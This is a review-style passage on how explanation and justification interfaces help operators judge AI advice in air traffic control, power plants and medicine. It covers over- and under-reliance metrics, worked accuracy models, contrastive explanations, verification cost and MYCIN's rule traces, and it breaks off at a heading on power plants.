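# Explanation and justification interfaces for operators of AI advisory systems

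## Operators, advisory systems and the two reliance errors

An AI advisory system recommends a diagnosis or an action but does not carry it out. The operator, who supervises the process or case and is responsible for the final decision, must judge how good the recommendation is. Such operators work in power plants, hospitals and air traffic control centres. Explanation and justification interfaces show the operator how or why the system arrived at its advice. The operator needs them most when the advice contradicts a plan already made.

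Suppose an air traffic controller sees two aircraft, A and B, converging at the same height. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum separation as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, at least one of which must hold at all times. The controller plans a single turn that takes A six miles behind B. The advisory system recommends the same turn plus a 1,000-foot descent, and the controller can't see why the descent is needed. It may be needed because a third aircraft, C, is coming the other way at A's height and would pass four miles from A after the turn. Or it may be unnecessary because C is already climbing out of the way and the system is still using C's old flight plan.

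The controller can accept the advice, modify it (by delaying the descent, say), override it and issue the turn alone, or check further, for instance by asking a colleague or looking up C's latest instructions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a similar list for anyone who finds a risk in a system's output: correct the output, halt the process, flag the case or escalate the decision. It adds that people can intervene only if they have both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. Checking also takes time, during which the aircraft keep converging. The verification cost of a piece of advice is the time and effort needed to find out whether it is correct.

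Such problems belong to cognitive ergonomics, which studies how mental processes such as perception, memory and reasoning affect people's work with machines, and how the machines affect those processes. Its practitioners design displays, tasks and training for people with limited attention, little time and information that may be wrong.

### Explanation, justification, trace and transparency

An explanation is any information a system gives about how or why it reached its advice. One kind is a trace, a record of the steps or rules that led to the output. A trace for the turn and descent might list the conflict between A and B, its type, the rule that matched and the resulting change of plan. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display like this, in which controllers can move back and forth along a timeline that links each conflict to its classification,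 the strategy the software agent picked from a ranked library, and the new plan.

A justification gives grounds for thinking the advice is correct. Here, the grounds are that after the turn alone, A would pass C at four miles and at the same height. If the system had an out-of-date flight plan for C, it would still produce an orderly trace, and the controller could read all of it without learning whether the descent is necessary. The system would also produce the same justification, but because the justification names C, a controller who knows that C is climbing could see at once that the advice rests on a mistake.

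The controller wants to know why the system advised a turn and a descent, and not just the turn. A contrastive explanation answers this by comparing the advice with the option the operator has in mind. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), on a computer model of British airspace, includes an explanation close to this kind. The agent turned aircraft A right because A would otherwise have lost separation from B, and it would have issued no instruction if B had been ten flight levels (1,000 feet) higher. This identifies the fact on which the instruction depends, but it compares acting with not acting, and the controller has already decided to act.

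A convincing explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report what produced the output. If a separate program looked at the air traffic afterwards and wrote a sentence about C, the sentence could describe the traffic correctly but be wrong about why the system produced its output.

Transparency is how much the interface shows of the system's inputs, reasoning and limits. In the example, displaying C's flight plan with the time of its last update might reveal the error without any explanation. Definitions of the term vary. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a paper on air traffic controllers, uses "transparency" for what a system is doing and how it works, and "explainability" for why it did one thing rather than another. Procter and colleagues include both the how and the why in transparency, and regulators use their own definitions.

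### Four outcomes of a disagreement

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a person who makes a decision, sees the system's advice and then decides again. If the first decision and the advice differ, and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator keeps own plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator wrong, advice right** | Correct reliance on the system: A descends and stays clear of C | Under-reliance: A stays level and passes C too closely |
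| **Operator right, advice wrong** | Over-reliance: A makes a needless descent | Correct self-reliance: A turns and stays level |

Over-reliance is following the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. An operator can easily avoid one of these errors by accepting all advice or rejecting all of it. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

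*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance, describes an older "traditional" view of over-reliance that also counts cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those cases because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. They also see an ethical difference between a person misled by the advice and one who would have made the error anyway.

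The kind of errors a system makes limits how well anyone can judge when to follow its advice. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person can learn to spot, from random errors, which have none. If all of a system's errors were random, case-by-case judgement would be useless, and the best policy would be to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the system. An error caused by an old flight plan is less of a problem than a random one because the controller can find it.

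### Automation bias, misuse and disuse

Psychologists studied these errors in cockpits and control rooms long before today's AI advisory systems existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

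Skitka measured both reliance errors in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Some had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directives for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

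The aid still did more good than harm overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The students with the aid put the accuracy of its directives at about 82%, when the true figure was 94%, so people can follow an aid's recommendations even while underestimating its accuracy.

These were students doing an unfamiliar task, but experience does not always protect people. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found complacency, the failure to monitor automation closely enough, in experts as well as novices. It appears when other tasks compete for attention, and simple practice does not remove it. In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and corrected fewer of the errors when correcting took extra work.

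An omission error doesn't fit in the table of disagreements, because there is no advice to accept or reject. Most recent experiments can't detect it for the same reason. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares American military cadets with the general public, looks for people who abandoned their first identification to match contrary AI advice, and acknowledges that its design did not allow for omissions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathology, describes the same approach of counting correct first judgements that people change after seeing wrong AI output. A commission error measured this way is the same as over-reliance.

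The older terms misuse and disuse concern automation as a whole more than single pieces of advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as over-reliance that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and disuse as neglecting or underusing automation. As an example of misuse, Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers.

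Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which designers cause by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose an alert sounds for 99% of real conflicts and 5% of harmless pairs of aircraft. If one pair in a thousand is a real conflict, 100,000 pairs produce 99 true alerts and 4,995 false ones. A controller who learns to ignore the alert will be right about 98% of the time it sounds, but will also dismiss the 99 true alerts.

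### Counting the two errors

To count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, a researcher has to record what the person would have done without the advice. Schemmer and colleagues ask for a decision before showing the advice, and then compute two ratios.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the fraction of cases in which the person switched to the AI's advice, counting only cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right.

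Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion of cases in which the person kept their initial answer, out of all cases where that answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who always told right advice from wrong would score 1 on each. Three invented controllers, Ito, Mensah and Ruiz, work through the same 200 simulated conflicts and make the same first plans. In 140 cases the plan and the advice agree (both are right in 126 and wrong in 14), and nobody changes the plan. In 40 cases only the advice is right, and in the remaining 20 only the plan is right.

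| | Ito | Mensah | Ruiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 40) | 30 | 25 | 40 |
| Keeps right plan against wrong advice (of 20) | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| RAIR | 30/40 = 0.75 | 25/40 = 0.63 | 40/40 = 1 |
| RSR | 12/20 = 0.60 | 7/20 = 0.35 | 0/20 = 0 |
| Final decisions that match the advice (of 200) | 178 | 178 | 200 |
| Correct final decisions (of 200) | 168 | 158 | 166 |

Ito and Mensah each switch to the system's advice in 38 of the 60 disagreements, and they end up agreeing with it equally often. But Mensah switches to 63% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, and so does not distinguish between the two. Ruiz agrees with the system every time and has no self-reliance.

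Ruiz and Ito differ little in accuracy, because accuracy depends on how often the system was right as well as on how the controllers used its advice. It can be calculated from RAIR, RSR and the frequency of each kind of disagreement. Schemmer and colleagues also propose an all-or-nothing test, on which reliance is appropriate only if the person and system together do better than either alone. The controllers' first plans were right 146 times and the system was right 166 times. Only Ito narrowly beat both figures.

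### Agreement, trust and satisfaction

Many experiments nonetheless report figures that do not distinguish Ito from Mensah. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, selected because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, ten RAIR, nine RSR, and eight each the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. Neither formula takes into account who was right. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise says that the "weight of advice", or how far a person moves an estimate towards the system's, describes reliance without showing whether it was appropriate.

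Even an overall measure of appropriate reliance can mislead, because when most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a measure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

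Trust ratings can miss changes in reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option available. In their experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice, and half of them also saw which words had influenced the system. The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and left RSR about the same. Trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a questionnaire alone would have found no effect.

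Self-reports have some value. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of .425 between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. However, this measure counts following bad advice as well as good. The trust people express in interviews may also depend on something other than correctness. In the study by Procter and colleagues, controllers could see from the display that one agent treated an aircraft closing at only 12 knots as a problem, though they called that speed "basically nothing". The researchers concluded that an agent could be transparent and safe and still not win controllers' trust if its way of controlling fell short of their professional standards.

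Satisfaction is an even poorer measure of reliance. Raees and Papangelis class it as a measure of perception, meaning contentment with the interaction or its outcome. Ruiz might be very satisfied with a system that saves so much thought, even while relying on it too much.

RAIR and RSR also have weaknesses. They require a decision made before seeing the advice, which 20 of the 22 experiments in the review asked for, but a controller at work may see the conflict and the advice together. A better system makes fewer wrong recommendations, which leaves less data for calculating RSR. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly on tasks with a single correct answer, whereas air traffic problems often have several. The turn alone and the turn with a descent may both keep the aircraft apart, so the controller and the system can disagree without either being wrong.

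## Theory: what an operator needs to settle a disagreement with the system

An operator who overrides the system gains when the advice was wrong and loses when it was right. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how accurate the operator and the system are, and on how well the operator can pick out the wrong advice. A few simplifying assumptions make this easy enough to calculate by hand.

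### When overriding pays

Take a task with two options, of which exactly one is right: the aircraft descends or it stays level. Working alone, the operator chooses correctly with probability p and the system with probability q. Assume that their errors are independent, so that the cases the operator gets wrong are no harder than average for the system. Assume also that the operator always keeps an answer that the system shares. The final decision is then right if both were right, if only the system was right and the operator switched, or if only the operator was right and kept the plan:

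accuracy = pq + q(1 − p) × RAIR + p(1 − q) × RSR

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, but calls RAIR the "hit rate" and expresses RSR as one minus the "false-alarm rate". The table applies the formula to 1,000 decisions by an operator who is right 80% of the time.

| | System right 90% of the time | System right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 776 |
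| Only the system right | 180 | 194 |
| Only the operator right | 80 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 6 |
| **Correct decisions if the operator:** | | |
| always obeys | 900 | 970 |
| has RAIR 0.8 and RSR 0.7 | 920 | 948 |
| has RAIR 0.8 and RSR 0.4 | 896 | 941 |
| judges every disagreement perfectly | 980 | 994 |

The operator and the 90% accurate system disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 69% of those. An operator with a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.7 reaches 92% accuracy, higher than either the operator or the system alone. If RSR falls to 0.4, accuracy drops to 89.6%, slightly below the 90% the operator would get by always following the system.

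The break-even point follows from the formula. Rejecting right advice loses a correct decision and rejecting wrong advice saves one, so overriding pays only if

RSR / (1 − RAIR) > q(1 − p) / p(1 − q)

The left side is how many times more likely the operator is to reject wrong advice than right advice. The right side is the odds that the system is right when the two disagree, here 180 to 80, or 2.25. The better operator in the table scores 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, which is above 2.25, but the worse one scores only 2.

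With the 97% system, the threshold rises to 8.1. The operator who scored 3.5 is as skilled as before but now makes 22 more errors per thousand decisions than someone who always follows the advice. Even with an RSR of 1, an operator who still rejected a fifth of the right advice would reach only 95.5% accuracy, below the system's 97%.

This operator can do slightly better than always obeying the system. Berger and colleagues distinguish between an operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their general willingness to accept advice. In their model, an operator who kept the same ability but adjusted their willingness to suit the system's 97% accuracy would accept about 99% of right advice and reject only 20% of wrong advice. Their accuracy would be 97.2%, or two more correct decisions per thousand than if they always obeyed. To improve on that, the operator has to get better at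 telling right advice from wrong.

In practice, people fall some way short of this. Berger and colleagues analysed ten sets of decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They were therefore 1.2 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. On these averages, they would have done better to accept the AI's advice every time. Given how often it was right when they disagreed, that ratio needed to be at least 1.6 for their own judgement to do as well.

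These are all averages, and an operator usually knows something about the case at hand. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but errs in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A controller who has just told aircraft C to climb is in a similar position. The 69% is only the controller's starting point, before looking at anything specific to the disagreement.

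### Shared errors and unequal costs

Operators and systems often learn from the same data and read the same instruments, so their errors tend to coincide. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the probability that both are wrong as the product of the two error rates plus a term that grows with the correlation between the errors. For the 80% operator and the 90% system, a correlation of 0.3 raises the number of shared errors from 20 to 56 per thousand. Disagreements fall from 260 to 188, and the system is right in 77% of them. The accuracy of the operator with RAIR 0.8 and RSR 0.7 drops from 92% to 90.2%, barely above the 90% from always following the system. At a correlation of about 0.67, the highest these error rates allow, the operator is wrong whenever the system is, so overriding it never helps.

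Errors that the operator and the system share are also the hardest to catch, because nothing prompts the operator to look. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy people. One positive verdict makes the disease 6.5% likely, and two based on separate evidence make it 83.1% likely. If the AI merely repeated the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, the probability would stay at 6.5%.

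Correlation neglect is treating the operator's verdict and the system's as independent when they rest partly on shared information. In the model of Amin and colleagues, people who do this can make worse decisions with an informative adviser than with none. If the AI keeps improving while people keep using it the same way, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person it assists, regardless of how much their information overlaps.

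The consequences of an error can matter more than the accuracy of the advice. Suppose failing to make a necessary descent is 50 times as bad as making a needless one, which wastes fuel and adds work. The controller should then follow advice to descend unless the chance that it is right is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the controller wants to descend and the system advises staying level, following wrong advice is the more serious error, so the controller should accept the advice only if it is more than 98% likely to be right. Operators therefore need much stronger grounds for overriding advice to take a precaution than for overriding advice that none is needed.

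Whether an operator should accept a recommendation also depends on the effort of working the case out alone. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models this choice. A correct decision scores 1 and a mistake scores −β. Working the case out subtracts λ and gives the right answer with probability a. The operator does best to accept whenever the system's chance of being right is at least a − λ/(1 + β). If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, even an operator who never errs (a = 1) should accept advice that is only 75% likely to be right. If β is 9, the threshold rises to 95%.

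### What an explanation has to supply

An explanation can help with a disagreement only if its content differs between right and wrong advice, so that it moves the operator away from the starting odds in the right direction. Suppose the display gives the age of the flight plan behind each recommendation, and the plan is out of date for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. The controller starts with a 69% chance that the advice is right. A current plan raises that chance to 91%, and an old one lowers it to 22%, which is enough to justify an override if wrongly overriding and wrongly accepting advice are equally harmful. With the 97% system, the same old flight plan would lower the chance only to 50%.

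A fluent explanation that the system would have produced whether its advice was right or wrong gives the controller no reason to move from 69%, though the controller may feel more certain. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* seem to have been like this, since people followed more advice whether or not it was right. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong across 16 experimental conditions with explanations.

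Disagreements often arise because one side has data that the other lacks. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed only from the system's inputs and its output does not help an ideal reasoner who already has both. An explanation can still help real people by pointing to something they overlooked, such as a third aircraft at the edge of the screen. It can help more by showing inputs that the operator never had.

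The operator also needs to see what information the system lacked. *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) points out that plant operators know the current state of the equipment, the maintenance under way and years of working practice, none of which the designer could foresee. If a system recommends rerouting coolant through a valve that a technician has just taken apart, a list of the inputs it used would show that they did not include the maintenance log.

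Sometimes the operator and the system have the same facts but different goals. The controller may accept a longer route for A to keep a height free for a later arrival, while the system minimises fuel. More data about C will not settle that disagreement, because the operator needs to know what the system is optimising. Rasmussen and Goodstein describe a plant as a hierarchy in which each level shows how the level above is achieved and why the level below is needed. They found that operators got plenty of information about how equipment worked but very little about why the designers had chosen it. Often nobody had written the reasons down, and the one person who knew them had moved to another job. Operators need those reasons when they are considering whether to overrule a safety interlock.

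The operator needs to know **the system's limits** to judge when to distrust it before an error appears. Rasmussen and Goodstein discuss emergency instructions that designers prepared for standard categories of accident, such as a small or a large pipe break. Real events vary more than the categories, and the available equipment depends on what is under repair, so the operator has to know what the designers assumed. Otherwise such aids risk giving "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events".

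An explanation must also offer **a check that fits the time available**, because the operator needs to use it before the decision is due. A controller can read the time of C's last update in a second or two, but reconstructing the system's predicted paths for all three aircraft might take too long.

### The parts of an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout for arguments shows where most of these items belong. Suppose an alarm sounds in a power plant and the system advises stopping a coolant pump. The operator wants to keep the pump running because stopping it would cut the plant's output.

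| Part | Its role | In the pump alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the argument asks the operator to accept | Pump 2 has a failing bearing and should stop now |
| Data | The facts behind the claim | Bearing temperature has risen from 70 to 95°C in ten minutes |
| Warrant | The rule that leads from the data to the claim | A bearing that heats up this fast has lost its lubrication and will soon seize |
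| Backing | The grounds for trusting the rule | The manufacturer's tests and eleven earlier failures at the plant |
| Rebuttal | The conditions under which the claim would not follow | The pump has only just started, or the temperature sensor is faulty |

A trace typically contains the claim, the data and a bare version of the warrant, which is enough to show how the system got from the data to the claim. An operator who doubts the rule also needs the backing, since eleven failures of the same pump would be stronger evidence than one failure of a different model. But the rebuttal is probably the most useful part in a disagreement, because it shows the operator which of the many things they know could overturn the advice. If the operator knows that a technician refitted the temperature sensor this morning, the rebuttal gives them a reason to look at the vibration reading before stopping anything.

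In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a review of research on knowledge-based systems, Gregor and Benbasat argue that explanations with this structure should be more persuasive and lead to more trust, agreement and acceptance. Some designers of expert systems have built their explanations on this scheme. But an explanation can have every part of the structure and still rest on a faulty sensor reading. If the structure persuades more operators whether or not the advice is correct, it will raise RAIR and lower RSR. The scheme helps to settle disagreements only as far as operators can check the data and rule out the rebuttals.

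Gregor and Benbasat also conclude that users want explanations when they notice an anomaly, want to learn, or lack a particular piece of knowledge. They add that users won't use an explanation that takes too much effort to get. This supports showing the rebuttal first and leaving the backing a click away.

### Why this and not that

Toulmin's scheme supports a single claim, but the operator is choosing between two. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires identifying a causal difference between them, as *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) recounts. For the turn and descent, the difference lies in C, because the turn alone would also resolve the conflict between A and B.

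Leaving out what the two options have in common also shortens the explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested this on software agents that choose actions from stored beliefs and goals. The typical contrastive explanation did not get longer as the full explanations did.

An explanation that compares the options can also let an operator check a recommendation when a one-sided explanation can't. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, in which a person must choose the exit with the shortest path from the start. If the AI draws only the path to the exit it recommends, the person still has to search for the other two paths. If it draws the shortest path to each exit, the person can compare all three at a glance. Fok and Weld offer this as a conjecture, but the reasoning applies to any choice in which "best" means better than the alternatives.

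The system has to identify which alternative the operator has in mind. If it explains why A should descend rather than climb, and the controller never thought of climbing, the explanation is irrelevant. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* recommends that the operator state the alternative, but this takes time and attention during a conflict. In some settings, the system could read the alternative from a plan the operator has already entered.

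Otherwise the system has to guess. People do this by working out what the questioner expected to happen, according to *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026). The same experiments found that large language models did not follow the human pattern, and that different models guessed differently. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), researchers instead trained a model on the exercises that unassisted people chose for fictional characters, and used it to predict the most likely wrong choice. This method suits teaching, where the system knows the right answer, but it suits a real disagreement less well because it assumes that the operator is mistaken. When the researchers made their simulated AI give wrong advice, the explanation compared one wrong option with another and left out the right one.

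Even a well-aimed contrast may lower overall accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports from earlier work that contrastive explanations reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, and the loss could outweigh the gain. By the accuracy formula, for the 80% operator and the 90% system, raising RSR by 0.2 adds 1.6 percentage points, but lowering RAIR by only 0.1 takes away 1.8.

### The cost of checking

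People often don't use the evidence an interface offers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is largely a choice. People can do the task themselves, check the advice, or simply accept it, and they pick whichever seems to offer the best return on their effort. On this account, people over-rely when checking takes too much effort for the benefit it brings, and an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier.

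This would account for why so many explanations had failed to help. In one earlier experiment, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another experiment, they estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed calories by ingredient, which were just as hard to judge. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would help more as the task got harder and the explanation easier to read, and that people would check more when a right answer was worth more. They tested these predictions with mazes.

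Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take hours to find but seconds to confirm. They think it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, as long as it lets the person confirm the answer. They classified 29 results from published experiments. The explanations allowed checking in only five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three people did as well with just the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known.

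This account implies that sensible operators will check less as systems become more accurate. Suppose that following wrong advice wastes ten minutes and that a check always reveals the error. In a disagreement with the 90% system, the advice is wrong 31% of the time, so an operator who would otherwise accept it should spend up to about three minutes checking. With the 97% system, the advice is wrong in 11% of disagreements, and a check is worth only about one minute. Explanations therefore have to become quicker to use as systems improve, or they will not be worth reading.

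A serious objection is that operators can't check some advice in time, however hard they try. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute. If they are 30 miles apart, they will breach the five-mile minimum in 100 seconds. A controller who needs two minutes to get an answer from a colleague in the next sector will get it too late. Other advice can't be checked yet because it is about the future. For example, no explanation can prove that a patient will deteriorate overnight. Fok and Weld accept this, and think that most real tasks allow little verification whatever the explanation.

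In such cases the operator can only go by what is likely. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by the strategy instead of the outcome, so that following the party more likely to be right counts as appropriate even when it turns out badly. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should accept the advice. But operators can follow this rule only if they already know how accurate the system is in cases like the present one, so its limits have to be explained in training, before the alarm. It can also help if one mistake would be worse than the other. A controller who can't find out in 100 seconds whether the descent is necessary can order it anyway and cancel it later if C turns out to be climbing.

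Rasmussen and Goodstein describe how plant designers automate the response to the most urgent cases. The designers rarely trust the automation completely, so they ask operators to watch it and step in if it fails. The operators still need the reasons behind an automatic action to judge whether to override it, and they have even less time to do so.

### Tool or teammate

An operator who has the right evidence and the time to use it may still react badly to a disagreement with the system. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the reaction depends largely on whether the operator thinks of the system as an advanced tool or as something like a human colleague. Disagreement with a tool is technical, and more evidence or a better method can resolve it. If the operator sees the system as a teammate, the disagreement can become a conflict over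 what is happening, who is in charge and whether the other party is being helpful. The operator then has to trust the system's intentions as well as its competence.

For the technical kind of disagreement, they use the Brunswik lens model, which treats a judgement as a weighting of cues. Each cue has a true strength, which is how well it predicts the outcome, and a weight that the person gives it. In one study they cite, people used an aircraft's range, speed and radar signature to judge whether it was hostile. The model can include a system as a second judge with its own weights, and so show exactly which cues the person and the system weight differently.

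Suppose a controller and a system rate the risk from a nearby aircraft on two cues, each scored from 0 to 1, and act if the weighted total exceeds 0.5. The aircraft is close (0.9) but approaching very slowly (0.1). The system gives closeness a weight of 0.8 and approach speed 0.2, for a total of 0.74. The controller's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, for a total of 0.34. Both totals use the same facts, but only the system's exceeds the threshold. An interface that displayed both sets of weights would show the controller that the disagreement is about how much approach speed should count relative to closeness, a question past records could answer.

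Matthews and colleagues suggest that the two sides might compromise by averaging their weights, which here gives 0.54 and a decision to act. Averaging makes sense if the two err in opposite directions, but if one side already has the right weights, averaging moves the decision away from the truth. It also doesn't supply a cue that both sides lack or correct one that a side has wrong, as with C's old flight plan.

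There is less evidence for the teammate half of the theory. In a simulation by the same research group, people assessed city scenes for threats alongside a robot that usually disagreed with them. Some could question the robot about its reasons, and some also heard it "thinking aloud". The researchers expected both features to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but people who had them trusted the robot less and compromised less than people who got a single message about how it worked or a statement of its good intentions. Matthews and colleagues suggest that conversation made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate, whereas people could forgive a tool for making mistakes.

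They arrived at that explanation after seeing the result, and a robot that constantly disagrees may annoy people however it talks. They also cite a study of simulated air traffic control that points partly the other way, in which people accepted more recommendations from agents that were more humanlike and lower in rank. The researchers call their theory preliminary. Both results concern how far people went along with the advice, so neither shows whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

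Rasmussen and Goodstein instead saw the computer as a stand-in for its absent designers, and the operator as the designers' representative on site, who finished the design for situations they had not foreseen. They wanted the computer to report the state of the plant in neutral terms, such as "coolant flow is below what this power level requires", in displays that operators could cross-check against their own judgement. An operator can dispute a statement like that by looking at a gauge, without deciding whether the computer is a tool or a colleague.

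## Design reports: justification interfaces in expert systems and supervision systems

By the time Rasmussen and Goodstein made these proposals in 1987, programmers had spent more than a decade building systems that could display their own reasoning. The best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose drugs. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning that it reasoned with rules its builders had collected from human experts.

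### MYCIN's trace

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To choose a drug, it had to identify the organism, so it looked for rules with a conclusion about the organism and asked the doctor for any facts those rules needed. One rule concluded that there was evidence for *E. coli* (strength 0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN asked each question because it was trying to apply a rule, so displaying the rule showed why it had asked. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN project's history of this work, recounts that the feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor. Randy Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW. In this simplified example, MYCIN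 has just asked whether the patient has serious burns.

| The doctor types | MYCIN displays |
|---|---|
| WHY | The rule it is trying: if the infection is bacterial and the patient has serious burns, there is evidence that the organism is *Pseudomonas* |
| WHY, again | The rule that needs this result: if the organism is *Pseudomonas*, consider the drugs that act against it |
| HOW, about "the infection is bacterial" | The rules and answers that led to this conclusion |

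The doctor could repeat WHY to move up from a question to the program's topmost goal, and use HOW to move down the other branches. A doctor who disagreed with the result could follow the chain of reasoning and find an error such as a mistyped laboratory value. But the trace lacked what Toulmin called backing, the support for the rule itself, so a doctor who doubted a rule could learn nothing more about it.

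William Clancey ran into this gap when he tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program. One of its rules was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey later recalled that he understood the words of the rule but not why it was correct. The reason is that the drug permanently stains growing teeth, a fact MYCIN didn't contain because it could apply the rule without it. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey's report on the problem, such rules are condensed from models of disease and can be justified only by those models.

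A rule's missing justification matters most when someone is considering overruling the advice. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case by reasoning about its justification. Suppose a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection, and the only available drug is one the rule forbids for young children because it stains their teeth. A doctor who doesn't know that reason can't weigh the staining against the risk of death, and so can't tell whether it is better to obey the rule or ignore it.

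MYCIN also lacked strategic explanations, which give the reasons for tackling a problem in a particular order. Darlington's *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* gives the example that infections in alcoholics often have unusual causes, so an expert may consider those first. Such strategies were only implicit in MYCIN's rules, but Clancey's later system, NEOMYCIN, stored the strategies separately.

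Another weakness was that MYCIN treated each question in isolation. The project's members found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the doctor knew, the facts about the patient and the earlier discussion.

The trace was still somewhat useful in disagreements. Darlington reports from earlier experiments that experts tend to prefer traces of how a system reached its conclusion, and that they use explanations to resolve disagreements more than non-experts do. Trainees use explanations more for learning. An expert can probably supply much of the missing backing from memory, as a paediatrician could for the tetracycline rule, but only for rules within their own field.

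The project's history lists five reasons for a system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The explanations were meant to help doctors understand a conclusion well enough to take responsibility for acting on it, and sometimes to persuade them that it was right. The list does not include catching wrong advice about the patient at hand, though a doctor who understood the reasoning might catch it.

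### Justifying advice in a power plant

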